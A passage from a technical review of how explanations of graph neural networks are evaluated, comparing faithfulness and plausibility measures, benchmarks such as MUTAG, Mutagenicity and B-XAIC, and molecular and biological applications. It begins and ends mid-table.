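| Keep the bonds but change nitrogen to carbon | not mutagenic | mutagenic |

The first two rows are the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity. The mask's scores are justified because the nitro group contains what each GNN uses. But the nitrogen detector's decision depends on the atom's element, which the mask omits and the sufficiency test leaves in place. Only the last two rows, which change only the bonds or only the features, distinguish the GNNs.

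### What each measure changes

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, Azzolin and colleagues list what common measures of sufficiency do to the parts of a graph outside the explanation:

| Measure | Change outside the explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Unfaithfulness | sets features to zero |
| Fidelity minus | sets features to zero and deletes edges |
| Robust fidelity minus | deletes random subsets of edges |
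| Probability of sufficiency | multiplies features by their relevance scores |

None of these measures changes the features inside the explanation, so none can show whether the explanation is sufficient because of those features or because of its connections. Robust fidelity doesn't change any features, so with the nitrogen detector it would give a perfect score to a single ring bond. Unfaithfulness would give that bond a poor score, because zeroing the other atoms' features hides the nitrogen.

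The choice of measure can change which model looks best. Azzolin and colleagues compared three GNNs that select their own subgraphs, on a synthetic benchmark called Motif2. When the test could swap the rest of the graph for part of another graph, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT 78. When it only deleted random edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These leads are small compared with the variation between runs. The third model, CIGA, moved much more: its score under the first test was 65 on familiar graphs, the lowest of the three, and 85 on graphs from a different distribution, the highest. (Scores also depend on whether the evaluator deletes edges structurally or suppresses their messages.)

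Common necessity measures also don't penalize padding an explanation with useless edges. For example, suppose a one-layer GNN is applied to a chain of nodes in which only the first edge can affect the explained node. Deleting that edge gives the same result as deleting the whole chain, so an explanation with 99 useless edges gets the same necessity score as one with only the useful edge. Deleting each edge with a fixed probability doesn't help, because the useful edge is equally likely to be deleted in both cases.

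Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. Deleting one edge always removes the useful edge from the perfect explanation, but removes it from the padded one only 1% of the time. When they expanded GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their measure fell from 54 to 34, while the random-deletion measure rose from 18 to 21.

### Scoring features and edges separately

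Nerini and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring every explainer separately on features and edges. They tested eight explainers on classification and regression tasks, using two-layer GCNs and GATs and generating about two million explanations.

Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, checks whether changing the input in the explainer's order lowers the model's output faster than changing it in a random order:

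pertinence = average over random orders of (1/K) Σ 1[C(k) < C_rand(k)]

C(k) is the output after the k highest-ranked changes, and C_rand(k) is the output after k random ones. K is the number of ranked changes needed to flip the prediction, capped at 100 or the number of available elements. Nerini and colleagues report K separately as "effective compactness", where lower is better.

The test removes edges by deleting them, which leaves the features intact. It changes a feature by copying in a value from a typical example of another class, because zero can be a meaningful value. But when the ranking reaches a neighbour's feature, the test replaces that feature in all the neighbours at once. The result can therefore show whether "nitrogen" matters among the neighbours, but not which atom it matters on.

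These are the pertinence scores for node classification:

| Explainer | Features | Edges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 |

A method that scores well on edges may not score well on features. Judged on edges alone, deconvolution is almost as good as Input×Gradient (0.84 and 0.86), but on features it scores much closer to the nominal random score of 0.5. GNNExplainer scores higher on features than on edges, and it also did so when the task was to classify edges (0.76 and 0.54) or predict a number for each node (0.67 and 0.48).

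The three-neighbour example, where the neighbours' values are 3, 0.5 and −1, shows why Input×Gradient beats saliency. The gradient with respect to each value is 1, so saliency ranks them equally. Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the value, which gives the actual contribution. For edges, the gradients already equal the contributions, but saliency usually ignores the sign, so it ranks the harmful neighbour (−1) above the helpful one with a value of 0.5.

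GNNExplainer follows gradients through the model, and GraphMask uses the model's hidden vectors. Nerini and colleagues therefore can't be quite right when they attribute the two methods' weaker results to a lack of access to the model's internals and a reliance on random perturbations. GNNExplainer's edge score is more likely weaker because its penalties push weights towards 0 or 1, which leaves little information about the order of the edges it keeps. This doesn't explain why its feature scores are so much better.

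Part of the answer may be that the feature test is easy when most features are zero. In Cora, one of the three datasets behind these averages, a paper contains on average about 19 of the 1,433 possible words (1.3%), so most random replacements swap one zero for another. An explainer can beat many random orders just by listing words that occur in the paper. GNNExplainer tends to do this when it multiplies features by a mask, since the mask can't affect an absent word. This would also explain how GNNExplainer could score 0.90 even though Funke and colleagues found that its feature weights on Cora were nearly uniform, because pertinence depends only on the order of the weights.

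### When a correct ranking scores below random

Pertinence counts ties as losses, which matters most when there are few edges. In the three-neighbour example, the best ranking deletes the edges to 3, 0.5 and −1 in that order, and the logit goes from 3.5 to 0.5, then 0, then 1. A random order that deletes the edge to −1 first and the edge to 3 second gives 4.5, 1.5 and 1. The best ranking has the lower logit after the first two deletions and ties after the third, so it scores 2/3 against this order.

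Averaged over all six possible orders, the best ranking scores only 0.44. A random ranking would average 0.22 here rather than 0.5. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties can push scores below 0.5, so GraphMask's 0.43 on edges doesn't prove that its rankings are worse than random.

If a GNN ignores edges, every step is a tie and every edge ranking scores zero. Low edge pertinence can therefore mean either that the explainer is poor or that no edges affect the GNN's prediction. Compactness is also ambiguous. In the three-neighbour example, edge compactness is 3 even though no set of deletions flips the label, and it would also be 3 if the third deletion flipped it.

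GNNExplainer's scores of 0.90 for features and 0.54 for edges don't show that features matter more to the GNNs, because the two scores come from different changes to the input and different numbers of steps. Comparing scores within a column is safer.

The benchmark also can't show how topology-only explainers compare with the rest, because Nerini and colleagues included only methods that score both features and edges. They also required each method to handle all the tasks and its software to have an explicit open-source licence. These criteria ruled out PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Nerini and colleagues' own evaluation library is proprietary, which will make the results harder to check.

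### House-Color

Longa and colleagues compare topology-only explainers, but in their tests an edge explanation's score also reflects features. They convert each edge mask to a node mask, then keep or remove whole nodes, including their features. On House-Color, where one house has a single colour that determines the label, a high score shows that the GNN needed the nodes in the explanation with their colours, but not that it needed the house's shape.

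The table shows how well each explanation matches the annotated house, along with its fidelity, which combines sufficiency and necessity. A match of 0.5 is chance level. GraphConv, Set2Set and MinCutPool are three other GNN architectures.

| GNN and explainer | Blue: match | Blue: fidelity | Green: match | Green: fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphConv, edge gradients | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
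| Set2Set, PGExplainer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| MinCutPool, guided backpropagation | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| GCN, node gradients | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

With GraphConv, edge gradients identify the house almost perfectly in both classes, but fidelity is high only for the blue class. This fits the earlier suggestion that some GNNs learn only one colour. If this GNN detects only blue houses, removing a green house doesn't change its prediction of green, so necessity is close to zero and lowers the combined score.

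The MinCutPool explanations show that a good match doesn't guarantee high fidelity in either class. Longa and colleagues found that these masks capture the coloured house well but also include a lot of noise.

The GCN result for blue is odd. A match of 0.00 means the explainer ranked the house's nodes below nearly all the others, yet fidelity was 0.61, the same as for the MinCutPool masks that highlighted the house. The GCN may rely on nodes outside the house, or it may behave strangely on partial graphs.

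### Infection

On the Infection benchmark, topology-only explainers did badly. Each node is labeled by whether it is infected, one or two steps from an infected node, or farther away. SubgraphX's agreement with the annotations was exactly 0.50 for every class and architecture, and so was GNNExplainer's wherever Longa and colleagues could score it. Integrated gradients, computed from node features, scored between 0.72 and 0.79 on all five architectures for nodes one or two steps from an infected node.

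One might expect this result when the deciding information is a mark on a node. But scores of exactly 0.50 suggest that the converted masks barely distinguished between nodes, so the result may have more to do with the conversion or the settings than with edge explanations in general.

The evaluation also discards some correct edge masks. Longa and colleagues drop any mask whose largest and smallest weights differ by less than 0.001, because they consider it uninformative. But the annotated explanation for an infected node is the node itself, with no edges, so the correct edge mask is all zeros and the filter would remove it.

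The sufficiency scores on Infection are hard to use for a different reason. The table shows the results of five node explainers for one architecture, GraphSAGE, on nodes one or two steps from an infection:

| Explainer | Match with annotation | Drop in probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAM | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | −0.19 |
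| Gradients | 0.48 | −0.19 |

(The published scores carry the label "F1 fidelity", but they fit the plain sufficiency difference, for which lower is better.)

For the middle class, the explanations differ a lot in how well they match the annotation but are almost equally sufficient. For the other two classes, the same five explainers had drops of 0.55 to 0.80. GraphSAGE probably gives most fragments of this graph the middle label, whatever they contain. That would make any explanation look sufficient when the predicted class is the middle one and insufficient otherwise.

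Longa and colleagues didn't measure necessity here, because removing an explanation can remove the node whose label the GNN is predicting. They warn that measuring sufficiency alone favors larger explanations.

Overall, node explainers scored higher than edge explainers on the two node-classification datasets but lower on graph classification. Longa and colleagues suggest that a node's position already determines the relevant neighbourhood, so the missing information is mostly about the nodes in it. This explanation fits Infection but not BA-Shapes, where all nodes have the same features.

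### Problems with annotated answers

Longa and colleagues adapted Infection from work by Faber and colleagues, who warn about default classes, as in House-Color, and about redundant evidence. For example, if a node has two infected neighbours, either one explains the label, and the GNN may use one or both. Longa and colleagues compare the explanation with every valid path and keep the best match, so an explainer that highlights one neighbour gets the maximum score even if the GNN relied only on the other.

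Accepting several answers prevents unfair penalties, but it makes plausibility even weaker evidence of faithfulness. A separate annotation for features would have the same problem. It could list "infected" as the correct feature, but the GNN might have learned to use "healthy" instead, since each node has exactly one of the two marks.

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a score that doesn't require annotations or changes to the original GNN's inputs. They train a new GNN with a penalty on its sensitivity to nodes that the explainer marks as irrelevant, then test it on graphs from a different distribution. The score is the percentage change in performance compared with an ordinary GNN. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, the explainer scores 10%.

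This score tests whether an explanation helps a new model, on the reasoning that real causes should remain predictive when other things change. It doesn't test whether the explanation describes the original GNN, so an explainer that correctly showed that GNN relying on a misleading shortcut could get a bad score. The penalty also applies to whole nodes, so the score can't show which of a node's features matter.

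### Explanations that encode the answer

Even a self-explainable GNN, whose classifier receives only the selected subgraph, can give an explanation that hides the reason for its prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain* (Azzolin et al.) describes an extractor that counts red and blue nodes, then selects an irrelevant violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones and an irrelevant green node otherwise.

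The classifier gets the answer from which node the extractor chooses, but the user sees no sign of the count. Training doesn't discourage this, because it rewards correct labels and small explanations. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five existing designs, including GSAT, can reach the best possible performance with explanations like these. They don't prove that training will always find such solutions.

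Suppose a graph has 30 red nodes and 20 blue ones, so the explanation is the green node. Several common tests would miss the problem:

- *Delete random edges.* The counts stay the same, and so does the label.
- *Keep only the green node.* There are now no red or blue nodes. The extractor treats a tie like a red majority and selects green again.
- *Remove the green node.* The classifier no longer receives the signal it expects, so the output changes and the green node looks necessary.

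The remedy they propose is the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation and adds back different parts of the original graph:

EST(R, G) = max d( f(G), f(G′) ), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

R is the explanation, f is the whole model and d measures the difference between two predictions. One possible G′ contains the green and violet nodes, 5 red nodes and all 20 blue ones. Blue nodes are now the majority, so the extractor selects violet and the label flips, even though the green node is still there. The green node is therefore not sufficient.

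### How often the tests catch them

To compare EST with existing measures, Azzolin and colleagues used models whose explanations they knew to be of this kind. They allowed each measure up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. For a sufficiency measure, one change of label was enough to reject the explanation. These are the percentages rejected for SMGNN, one of the three architectures they tested:

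| Dataset | Keep only the explanation | Delete random edges | Swap the rest of the graph | EST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Handwritten digits | 88 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 59 | 72 | 99 | 96 |
| Sentences | 8 | 4 | 14 | 54 |

EST was the most consistent measure, but it missed about half of the bad explanations on two datasets. In a further test, a larger budget raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other measures either didn't improve or levelled off at about 17%. Swapping the rest of the graph worked slightly better than EST on MUTAG, but it also wrongly rejected some explanations that contained everything relevant.

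Ordinary training can also produce uninformative explanations. With SMGNN on the red and blue graphs, EST rejected 87% of explanations, while the test that keeps only the explanation rejected 54%. On MUTAG, EST rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations, which tended to highlight single, weakly informative atoms instead of functional groups. GSAT was still about 81% accurate.

On the sentence dataset, EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations, but only because GSAT returned the entire graph, which left nothing to add back. EST tests for missing evidence, so it can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation that already contains the evidence.

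A rejection isn't proof of a bad explanation either. Some graphs that EST builds look unlike anything in the training data, and the label may change for that reason alone. Since EST uses the largest change it finds, a single such graph can cause a rejection. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to trust an unfaithful explanation.

This failure can occur in self-explainable GNNs because the classifier can learn during training to use information that the extractor encodes in the mask. GNNExplainer and similar methods avoid it because they explain a GNN that was trained without their masks, although their masks can mislead in other ways.

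Adding a feature mask wouldn't fix the problem. In the example, the mask could mark "green" as the important feature of the green node. That would correctly describe the classifier, but the explanation would still omit the count of red and blue nodes. A test can only uncover the count if it changes nodes outside the explanation and reruns both the extractor and the classifier.

### Edges that no score can separate

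The problem with nitrobenzene's two interchangeable oxygens also affects whole groups of atoms. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, two nitro groups sit on opposite sides of a carbon ring, and no test based on the GNN's output can rank one above the other.

Without hydrogens, the molecule has 12 bonds, which fall into four sets of interchangeable bonds:

- four nitrogen–oxygen bonds
- two carbon–nitrogen bonds
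- four ring bonds next to a nitro group
- two other ring bonds

Every set has an even number of bonds, so an explanation with five bonds has to split a set, for example by including all the nitrogen–oxygen bonds but only one carbon–nitrogen bond. A chemist might conclude that the GNN treats the two groups differently.

*Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* finds symmetry of this kind in 93.4% of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity. In each of the 25 MUTAG molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups, integrated gradients gave both groups the same total score. But in 6 of them, the ten highest-scoring edges included exactly one of the groups, and which one depended on the order in which the software stored the edges.

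A feature mask can't break such a tie, because interchangeable atoms have identical features. Ties can also arise from the choice of features that the GNN reads. Chemists often draw a nitro group with one single and one double nitrogen–oxygen bond, but a GCN that doesn't read bond types can't distinguish the two. In MUTAG, 16.2% of edges belong to a set that the GCN treats as interchangeable but a chemist would not.

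Stability scores don't reveal the arbitrary choice either. Nerini and colleagues give gradient methods a perfect 1.00 for stability because these methods return the same scores every time. Software that always breaks ties by storage order also repeats its results. In the symmetry study, choosing at random among the equivalent edges lowered stability to 0.80, although the explanations were equally faithful.

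It proposes showing a whole set whenever the cutoff would split it. This added an average of 0.43 edges per graph and took 0.11 milliseconds.

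## Explanations of molecular predictions

In a molecule, topology and features each limit the other. Carbon usually forms four bonds, nitrogen three and oxygen two, so an atom's element restricts how it can connect, and we can often infer its element from its connections. This makes it hard to tell whether a GNN used topology or features.

### Atom features that describe structure

Chemists often store a molecule as a line of text. Nitrobenzene, for example, is `O=[N+]([O-])c1ccccc1`. Software turns the text into a graph and computes features for each atom. Domnjuk, de Wiljes and Geitner (2026), in *A light-weight Graph Neural Network for the prediction of 31P Nuclear Magnetic*, list 29 atom features, and many of them describe more than the atom itself:

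| What the feature describes | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| The atom | atomic number, mass, electronegativity |
| Its bonds | number of neighbours, total bond order |
| Its neighbours' elements | number of neighbours that aren't carbon |
| The surrounding structure | ring membership, size of the smallest ring, aromaticity |

For the nitrogen in nitrobenzene, these features would include a charge of +1, three neighbours (two of them not carbon) and no ring membership. A GNN could probably recognize a nitro group from this one row of numbers, without passing any messages. Masking the nitrogen–oxygen bonds would leave the neighbour counts in that row unchanged.

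A GNN can also use an atom's connections instead of its features. MUTAG gives every atom's element, but the decision-tree GNN that Müller and colleagues trained on it identified oxygen atoms by their number of neighbours.

A drawing of a highlighted nitro group shows elements as well as bonds, so a chemist will naturally take the letters N and O as part of the explanation, even if the mask scores only bonds. This ambiguity is easier to notice with rings. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a non-mutagenic molecule in which integrated gradients highlighted every bond. It was unclear whether the evidence was the aromatic bonds or the aromatic carbons. Scoring the atoms instead didn't help, because it highlighted every atom.

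### Bond and feature scores for phosphorus compounds

Domnjuk and colleagues predict a phosphorus atom's chemical shift, a measurement from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy that depends on the electrons around the atom. To explain one of their GNNs, nmrMPNN, they used GNNExplainer with one weight per bond and one per feature of each atom. With 29 features per atom, a molecule of 18 atoms (the median in their dataset) has at least 522 feature weights.

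The weights for each atom were added up, and important atoms were drawn as larger circles. The pictures show which atoms mattered but not which of their features did, so readers don't see most of the extra detail in the individual weights.

They discuss two explanations in detail. In the first, the GNN predicted the measured shift of 43.8 parts per million (ppm) exactly. The most important atom was the oxygen bonded to the phosphorus, as a chemist would expect, and distant atoms mattered slightly less. The bond scores were harder to understand because, apart from those for bonds to the phosphorus, they looked almost random. For example, a sulfur–carbon bond scored higher than a sulfur–nitrogen bond that was closer to the phosphorus.

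In the second case, the GNN predicted 78 ppm for a compound with a measured shift of 406 ppm. GNNExplainer ranked the methyl groups above the oxygens next to the phosphorus, and its top bond was between two ring carbons. These odd scores could accurately reflect how the GNN made a very bad prediction, or they could be noise from the explainer. Domnjuk and colleagues compared the scores with chemical knowledge but did not report rerunning the GNN without the highlighted parts, so we can't tell which.

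They tested features more directly on a different GNN, SDGNN, by replacing one feature at a time with random noise. Its average error is normally about 9 ppm, and it rose by these amounts:

| Feature replaced | Increase in error (ppm) |
| --- | --- |
| Atom: is it phosphorus? | 38.6 |
| Atom: number of non-carbon neighbours | 20.8 |
| Atom: number of non-hydrogen neighbours | 13.4 |
| Atom: size of the smallest ring | 6.6 |
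| Bond: size of the smallest ring | 2.4 |

Domnjuk and colleagues conclude that atom features dominate the model's performance. But the second, third and fourth rows all describe connections, so this doesn't mean that structure is unimportant. The test probably also underestimates the importance of features that have near-duplicates. For instance, replacing an atom's mass with noise leaves its atomic number intact.

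### Node scores without edge scores for enzymes

van der Weg, Merdivan and colleagues (2025), in *TopEC*, trained GNNs to predict which reaction an enzyme catalyses from the three-dimensional structure around its binding site. In one version each node is a residue (one amino acid of the protein), and in another each node is an atom. Edges join nodes that are close together in space.

Since these edges aren't chemical bonds, van der Weg and colleagues decided that edge scores would have no clear chemical meaning. They removed the edge mask from GNNExplainer and used the remaining mask, on node features, to give each residue or atom one importance score.

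Van der Weg and colleagues checked the scores against a database of catalytic sites, using only enzymes that the GNN had classified correctly. The residue model classified 232 of 364 enzymes correctly, but its scores didn't consistently separate the residues involved in binding or catalysis from the others. Residues scored as important seemed to alternate along the protein without a clear pattern, which they suggest may be noise from GNNExplainer.

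The atom model got only 142 right, but its explanations made more sense. Within catalytic residues, the atoms that usually take part in reactions tended to score higher, such as the two ring nitrogens of histidine and the two side-chain oxygens of aspartic acid. Exceptions included one of the oxygens in glutamic acid. Other atoms near the binding site had a wide range of scores, so a high score alone doesn't identify a catalytic atom. The atom model covered a smaller region, and van der Weg and colleagues couldn't determine whether its explanations improved because of this narrower focus or because of the added atoms.

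They also tested what the residue model relies on by changing its input in two ways:

- *Change the residue types but keep the positions.* Relabelling every residue as alanine, a small amino acid, lowered performance markedly. So did relabelling only the catalytic residues. With random relabelling, the median score collapsed once about 20% of the residues had changed.
- *Keep the types but move the residues.* Performance fell when the random shifts reached 0.75 ångström, about half the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

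These tests are better evidence that the GNN uses both features and geometry than the importance scores are. Alanine is also a more sensible baseline than zero because it is a real amino acid, although a binding site made entirely of alanine would be very unusual.

The GNN receives the distances between residues through its edges, so a mask on node features leaves out information the GNN demonstrably uses. Dropping the edge scores makes the explanation easier to read but less complete. The phosphorus study suggests that edge scores can be hard to interpret even when the edges are real bonds.

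### MUTAG and Mutagenicity are different datasets

MUTAG contains 188 molecules and Mutagenicity contains 4,337. Müller and colleagues point out that several papers, including those that introduced GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, use Mutagenicity but call it MUTAG.

The mix-up affects which explanations can be correct. Every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so its presence can't distinguish the mutagenic molecules from the others. The data come from *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*, in which Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues studied what makes some nitro compounds more mutagenic than others. The main factors were hydrophobicity, which is how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water, and the energy of the molecule's lowest empty orbital. Compounds with three or more fused rings were also much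 more mutagenic than those with one or two.

*Structural features of nitroaromatics that determine mutagenic activity in Salmonella typhimurium* similarly reports that mutagenic activity increased with the number of rings added to nitrobenzene. Activity also depended on the nitro group's orientation, which an ordinary graph of atoms and bonds doesn't record.

The decision-tree GNN found a rule for MUTAG that is 89% accurate. It counts the atoms that have three neighbours, each with at least two neighbours of its own, and predicts "mutagenic" if there are four or more. We can apply this to three simple molecules:

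| Molecule | Fused rings | Atoms counted | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrobenzene | 1 (a single ring) | 1 | not mutagenic |
| 1-Nitronaphthalene | 2 | 3 | not mutagenic |
| 9-Nitroanthracene | 3 | 5 | mutagenic |

For these molecules, the rule matches the finding about three fused rings. An explainer that highlighted the nitro group in nitroanthracene would match the usual annotation but miss most of what this model counted.

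### Disagreement about the correct groups

In Mutagenicity, not every molecule has a nitro group, so the group can help to predict the label. Researchers still disagree about the rest of the annotation:

- *NICE* (2026) uses both nitro (NO₂) and amino (NH₂) groups as the correct explanations.
- *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual* (2022), which introduces an explainer called CF², argues that NH₂ has very little influence. Amino groups need activation by enzymes to become fully mutagenic, and it states that the dataset excludes tests with this activation. It considers a benzene ring with NO₂ the only motif that distinguishes the classes.
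- *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) examines a GNN trained on a version with about 6,500 molecules. Its explanations include nitro groups, fused aromatic rings, aromatic amines, azides and epoxides, all of which the toxicology literature also lists.

An explainer that highlights an amino group would therefore be right under the first annotation and wrong under the second. The third result suggests that both lists may be too short, although a different model could have learned fewer groups.

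Even if everyone agreed on the nitro group, they could disagree about which bonds to highlight. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presents RCExplainer, which gives the most weight to the carbon–nitrogen bond because cutting it separates the nitro group from the ring. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compares an RCExplainer explanation of size 1 with a CF² explanation of size 3 that removes the nitro group. Both change the prediction. RCExplainer's is better by the usual measure because it is smaller, but *GNNX-BENCH* treats removing the whole group as the best answer.

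### Benchmarks with known rules

Replacing measured properties with labels that follow a known rule can avoid such disagreements. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues labeled molecules using rules such as "contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group". They included equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second, and neither, so a GNN couldn't do well by detecting just one. However, the annotated explanations are sets of atoms, and the benchmark converts bond scores to atom scores by splitting each bond's score between its two atoms. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a GNN used the bonds or the atom types.

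*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) provides a benchmark of 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, with separate correct explanations for atoms and bonds. In three tasks, a model predicts whether a molecule contains a boron atom, a phosphorus atom or a halogen. The correct explanation for a "yes" is that atom, without any bonds. The other four tasks involve rings or larger patterns, so their correct explanations include both atoms and bonds.

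To check that their GIN used the annotated atoms, Proszewska and colleagues changed those atoms to carbon without changing the connections. The table shows F1 scores, where 100 is perfect:

| Task | Original molecules | Atoms changed to carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boron | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Phosphorus | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Halogens | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Indole (two fused rings with one nitrogen) | 99.3 | 8.6 |
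| PAINS (patterns that interfere with drug tests) | 94.0 | 39.6 |

Indole shows what topology-only explanations can miss. The test replaces ring atoms with carbon, and since eight of indole's nine ring atoms are already carbon, only the nitrogen changes. The rings keep their shape, but the GNN almost always stops predicting indole. An edge mask could highlight both rings perfectly without showing that the prediction depends on the nitrogen.

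Proszewska and colleagues measured how well explainers find the correct atoms or bonds, with 0.5 as chance level. For molecules without the pattern, they measured how often an explainer gives no atom or bond an unusually high or low score.

| Explainer | Atoms: finds pattern | Atoms: avoids false highlights | Bonds: finds pattern | Bonds: avoids false highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
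| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 | – | – |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.72 | 0.02 |

PGExplainer was best at finding relevant bonds, but it also singled out bonds in 98% of the molecules where there were none to find. Deconvolution often gave inconsistent explanations, scoring a molecule's atoms fairly evenly but its bonds unevenly. The atom and bond columns aren't directly comparable because the bond averages leave out the three single-atom tasks, which were the easiest for atom explanations.

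A trained GNN may use a shortcut that its designers didn't intend. *WOMBAT* (2026) avoids this problem by using 14 GNNs with weights set by hand to detect particular chemical patterns. Researchers know the rule each model follows, so they can compare an explanation with that rule instead of relying on an annotated dataset.

### Impossible molecules

Masking often leaves a molecule that couldn't exist, but how much this matters depends on the task. Proszewska and colleagues generated molecules by combining atoms at random. Many were chemically invalid, but their GIN still detected boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole at least 98% of the time. A GNN that uses a simple, local rule may therefore stay accurate on impossible molecules.

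Results were more worrying for a less simple property, hERG inhibition, a side effect of some drugs that can endanger the heart. In *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) tested explainers by keeping the 10% of atoms that each ranked highest and masking the rest. For each of the six explainers they applied to a GIN, the predicted label changed 49% of the time. Such different methods are unlikely to be equally good, so the GIN probably gave nearly every heavily masked molecule the same label, regardless of which atoms remained.

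Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing real molecules. Domnjuk and colleagues looked at how SDGNN's predictions changed across series of similar phosphorus compounds. In one series, each additional carbon two bonds from the phosphorus raised the predicted shift by 13.6 ppm, compared with 13.5 ppm in the literature. This is good evidence that the GNN learned a real chemical trend, but it doesn't explain any single prediction.

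### Masking whole chemical groups

Another response is to split a molecule into chemically plausible fragments and mask one whole fragment at a time, as in earlier work by Wu and others that Musiał and colleagues describe. This avoids explanations that contain half a nitro group, but the GNN still receives a molecule with a missing part.

Musiał and colleagues built a self-explainable GNN, SEAL, that doesn't need to remove fragments from its input. It divides the molecule into fragments before making a prediction, then adds up their contributions:

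prediction score = b + c₁ + c₂ + …

Here b is a constant, and each c is the contribution of one fragment. Nitrobenzene would have two fragments, the ring and the nitro group. A chemist can see how much the nitro group contributed by reading its term or leaving that term out of the sum, neither of which creates an impossible molecule.

The contributions aren't completely separate, because fragments can still exchange messages. SEAL uses different weights for messages within fragments and messages between them, and a penalty shrinks the between-fragment weights. With a strong enough penalty, each contribution depends mostly on its own fragment. A strong penalty helped with finding phosphorus, but no penalty worked best for PAINS.

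Fragments also make it harder to separate features from topology, since each one contains both. On *B-XAIC*'s boron task, SEAL scored 0.88 for finding the correct atom, while several gradient methods scored 1.00. Musiał and colleagues attribute SEAL's lower score to boron often being part of a large fragment, so SEAL highlights its neighbours too. On the indole task, where the correct answer is a larger group of atoms, SEAL scored 0.96 and the best gradient method scored 0.87.

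SEAL's predictions were about as good as a GIN's for hERG (an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.86). They were somewhat worse for inhibition of CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks down drugs (0.81 compared with 0.86).

### Evidence from chemists

Musiał and colleagues also asked chemists to choose between explanations. For each of 19 randomly selected compounds, the chemists saw nine drawings and chose the one that best highlighted the atoms that make the compound more soluble in water. All participants had at least a master's degree in chemistry, but the description of the study gives only the percentages of votes, not the number of participants.

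The drawings came from SEAL, six other explainers and two random controls, one highlighting random atoms and the other random fragments. Each drawing highlighted about half of the atoms, and the chemists didn't know which method had produced it.

SEAL received the most votes for 14 of the 19 compounds. Integrated gradients, deconvolution and Input×Gradient each came first for a few, with some apparent ties. GNNExplainer, saliency and guided backpropagation never came first.

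The chemists' judgments are decent evidence that chemists find SEAL's explanations more plausible than the alternatives. They aren't evidence that the explanations are more faithful, because the chemists judged the drawings by their own knowledge of solubility and not by what the GNN had used. The chemists also didn't have to use the explanations for anything, such as predicting the GNN's output for a new molecule or finding a mistake in how it makes predictions.

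The study doesn't compare topology with features either. Every drawing highlighted atoms, and none showed bonds alone or marked particular features. No study seems to have given chemists both kinds of explanation for the same prediction. Researchers could compare the two directly by showing one group of chemists the important bonds and another group the important atom features, then asking both groups how the GNN's output would change if nitrobenzene's nitrogen became a carbon.

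## Explanations of gene, protein and brain networks

The edges of a biological network are usually less certain than chemical bonds, such as the one joining nitrobenzene's ring to its nitrogen. Some edges come from noisy measurements and others from databases, and a missing edge may only mean that nobody has studied that pair of proteins. An edge mask weights each edge without accounting for how good the evidence for it is.

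Features also matter more in these networks than in molecular graphs. We can often guess an atom's element from its connections, but we can't work out a gene's mutation rate from a list of the proteins it interacts with. A topology-only explanation can therefore leave out the main evidence for a prediction.

### Cancer driver genes

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards simplified graph neural networks for identifying cancer driver genes*, trained a GNN called SGCD to find driver genes, whose mutations help cause cancer. Each node is a gene, and an edge joins two genes whose proteins interact. The interactions came from several databases, with a minimum confidence score of 0.5 for one and 0.85 for another. A different cutoff would give an explainer a different set of edges to choose from.

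Each gene has 64 features, four for each of 16 types of cancer. The four are its mutation rate and changes in its number of copies, its activity and its methylation (chemical tags on DNA that can affect activity).

SGCD combines message passing with two ordinary neural networks. One reads the gene's row of the adjacency matrix, which lists its partners, and the other reads its features. Li and colleagues trained versions without some of these parts and measured AUPRC, a score that is high when a model finds the rare driver genes with few false alarms:

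| Parts of the model | AUPRC |
| --- | --- |
| Message passing only | 0.756 |
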